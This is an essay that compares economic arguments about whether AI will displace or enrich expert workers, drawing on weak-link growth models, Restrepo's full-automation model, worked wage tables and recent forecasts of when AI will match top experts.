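A profession's future depends on how quickly new problems appear. Suppose 1,000 kinds of case need an expert, and AI learns 200 of them a year. If 50 new kinds appear each year, experts will run out of cases in about seven years. If 250 appear, experts will have more to do each year. Shipper expects something like this growth in work, and Catalini and colleagues expect something like the decline, but neither has measured how quickly new kinds of case appear or how quickly AI learns them. beSpacific quotes a report in The Verge that predicts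 a gradual change, in which a growing number of people teach AI to do their old jobs.

### What if a few tasks stay human?

People could remain essential even if AI did nearly everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which tasks are "weak links", so that even an unlimited amount of one can't make up for a shortage of another. With one choice of numbers, their formula for total output is:

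Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ)

Each numbered Y is the amount of one task that gets done. Suppose AI takes over nine of ten tasks and one person does the tenth at the same speed as before.

| Amount AI does of the nine tasks | Total output compared with before | Share of income for the person doing the tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as before | 1 times | 10% |
| 10 times as much | 5.3 times | 53% |
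| 100 times as much | 9.2 times | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 100% |

As in O-ring automation, the remaining human work becomes more valuable as the machines improve. If machines do nine of a job's ten tasks and few people can do the tenth, those people become extremely well-paid experts. If anyone can do the tenth task, workers from the other nine can move into it, and expertise earns no premium. The last human task might be installing equipment rather than designing it.

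Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving their existing machines, they would have missed out on 87% of productivity growth up to 2023. In a simulation that continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

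These dates are rough because the paper is a preliminary draft and Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic." Even the faster scenario is based on the computer industry's past record, so it may be too slow for AI, which went from struggling with research mathematics to solving famous problems within a couple of years.

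Slow-moving organisations could also delay AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

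Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) gives three reasons why AI can't easily take over positions of authority. People share sensitive information only with someone they trust, someone has to be liable when a decision causes harm, and people who can't judge a decision want a fair process. These reasons apply more directly to managers and judges than to technical specialists. Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions so that the benefits of AI arrive sooner, for instance by speeding up drug testing. If such reforms succeed, some of the bottlenecks will disappear.

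Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is consistent with the work for METR and Epoch AI, in which models designed weak experiments. But the experts who write grading lists for AI companies are trying to make open-ended work checkable, and the gap could narrow if they succeed.

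### What if AI can do everything?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what would happen if AI could do every valuable kind of work with enough computing power, and computing power kept growing. Restrepo, an economist on an advisory council at Anthropic, distinguishes work that must expand for the economy to keep growing ("bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and advancing science) from work that doesn't have to ("supplementary" work, such as literature and hospitality). In the model, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

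People often object that comparative advantage will protect human workers. A country that is worse at producing everything can still gain from trade by specialising in what it does least badly. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of this argument in which people are like ants to a superhuman AI, but the AI might still trade with them because its own time has other uses.

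This guarantees work but not good pay. Suppose an economy produces only articles, and each article takes an hour of reporting and an hour of writing. Five reporters and five writers produce five articles an hour and share the income equally, so each earns 0.5 articles an hour. Then AI becomes able to do an hour's worth of writing with 2 units of computing and an hour's worth of reporting with 8. An article now takes 10 units of computing, so each unit is worth 0.1 articles. A writer's hour saves 2 units and earns 0.2 articles, while a reporter's saves 8 units and earns 0.8.

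| Computing available per hour | Articles per hour | Writer's hourly pay | Reporter's hourly pay | People's share of all income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 units | 15 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 33% |
| 1,000 units | 105 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 10,000 units | 1,005 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5% |

Everyone still has work, because each hour a person works frees computing for other uses. But the writers' pay falls by 60% and doesn't recover even when the economy produces 200 times as much as before. If AI later needs only 0.1 units of computing to do an hour's worth of writing, a writer will earn the equivalent of about 0.01 articles an hour.

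Human reporters can't keep all the reporting work either. If AI did only the writing, the economy would be stuck at five articles an hour, however fast AI wrote. Producing more would require using some of the computing for reporting. Restrepo's argument that AI takes over every bottleneck follows the same reasoning. Weak links are therefore also a reason to automate the last human tasks as soon as AI can do them.

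Total pay in the example stays at five articles an hour. Restrepo proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AI, because people could always go on producing things among themselves as they used to. But the proof assumes that only computing and human labour are scarce. If data centres pushed up the price of land and energy, people working without AI would have to pay more for them too. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited, since AI would also help supply more of both.

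The assumption that computing can replace every kind of work is also open to doubt. Restrepo argues that an AI as good as the best therapists, and available at any hour, would make up for its lack of a human touch. This argument fails if some customers insist on a person at any price, but that would be an extreme form of the human-made premium.

Computing may also stay scarce for some time. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can do about 10²¹ operations a second, and that one human brain can do 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those numbers, the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But the estimate of the world's computing dates from 2023, and AI can do many tasks with far less computing than a brain uses.

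Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, highlight that in Restrepo's model, wages adjust smoothly on the path to this future if a shortage of computing holds back automation, but abruptly if the limit is what AI knows how to do. In the second case, experts can earn a large premium for the tasks AI hasn't learned, then lose it suddenly when AI learns the last one.

### When might AI match top experts?

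The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates. Its forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more.

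The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in late November, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 but also saw about a 20% chance that rapidly self-improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues doubt forecasts based on that idea, because most of the supporting tests use tasks with easily checked answers. But recent forecasts have usually been too cautious. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that even AI experts had expected slower progress. That is a reason to take the early dates seriously as forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but they are less useful for predicting when employers will stop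 needing experts, as the continuing shortage of radiologists shows.

### What would tell these views apart?

Each view makes at least one prediction that the others don't:

| View | Distinctive prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Shipper | Employers want more experts in the fields where AI improves most, even after it passes each new test |
| Catalini and colleagues | AI companies stop hiring experts from a field once models have learned its work, and other employers then need fewer of them |
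| Jones and Tonetti | Growth speeds up only slowly until machines take over the last human tasks |
| Kapoor and colleagues | The same AI changes work much sooner where organisations and rules adapt to it |
| Restrepo | Wages stop rising with the economy and follow the cost of computing that could replace people |

Both Shipper and Restrepo could explain higher pay for experts over the next few years. Shipper would expect it anyway, and Restrepo would expect it if AI had learned most of the experts' tasks but not yet the last one. Software may provide an earlier test, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. If AI also learns to decide when to rewrite a program and what to keep, and firms still hire additional senior engineers several years later, Shipper's argument will look much stronger.
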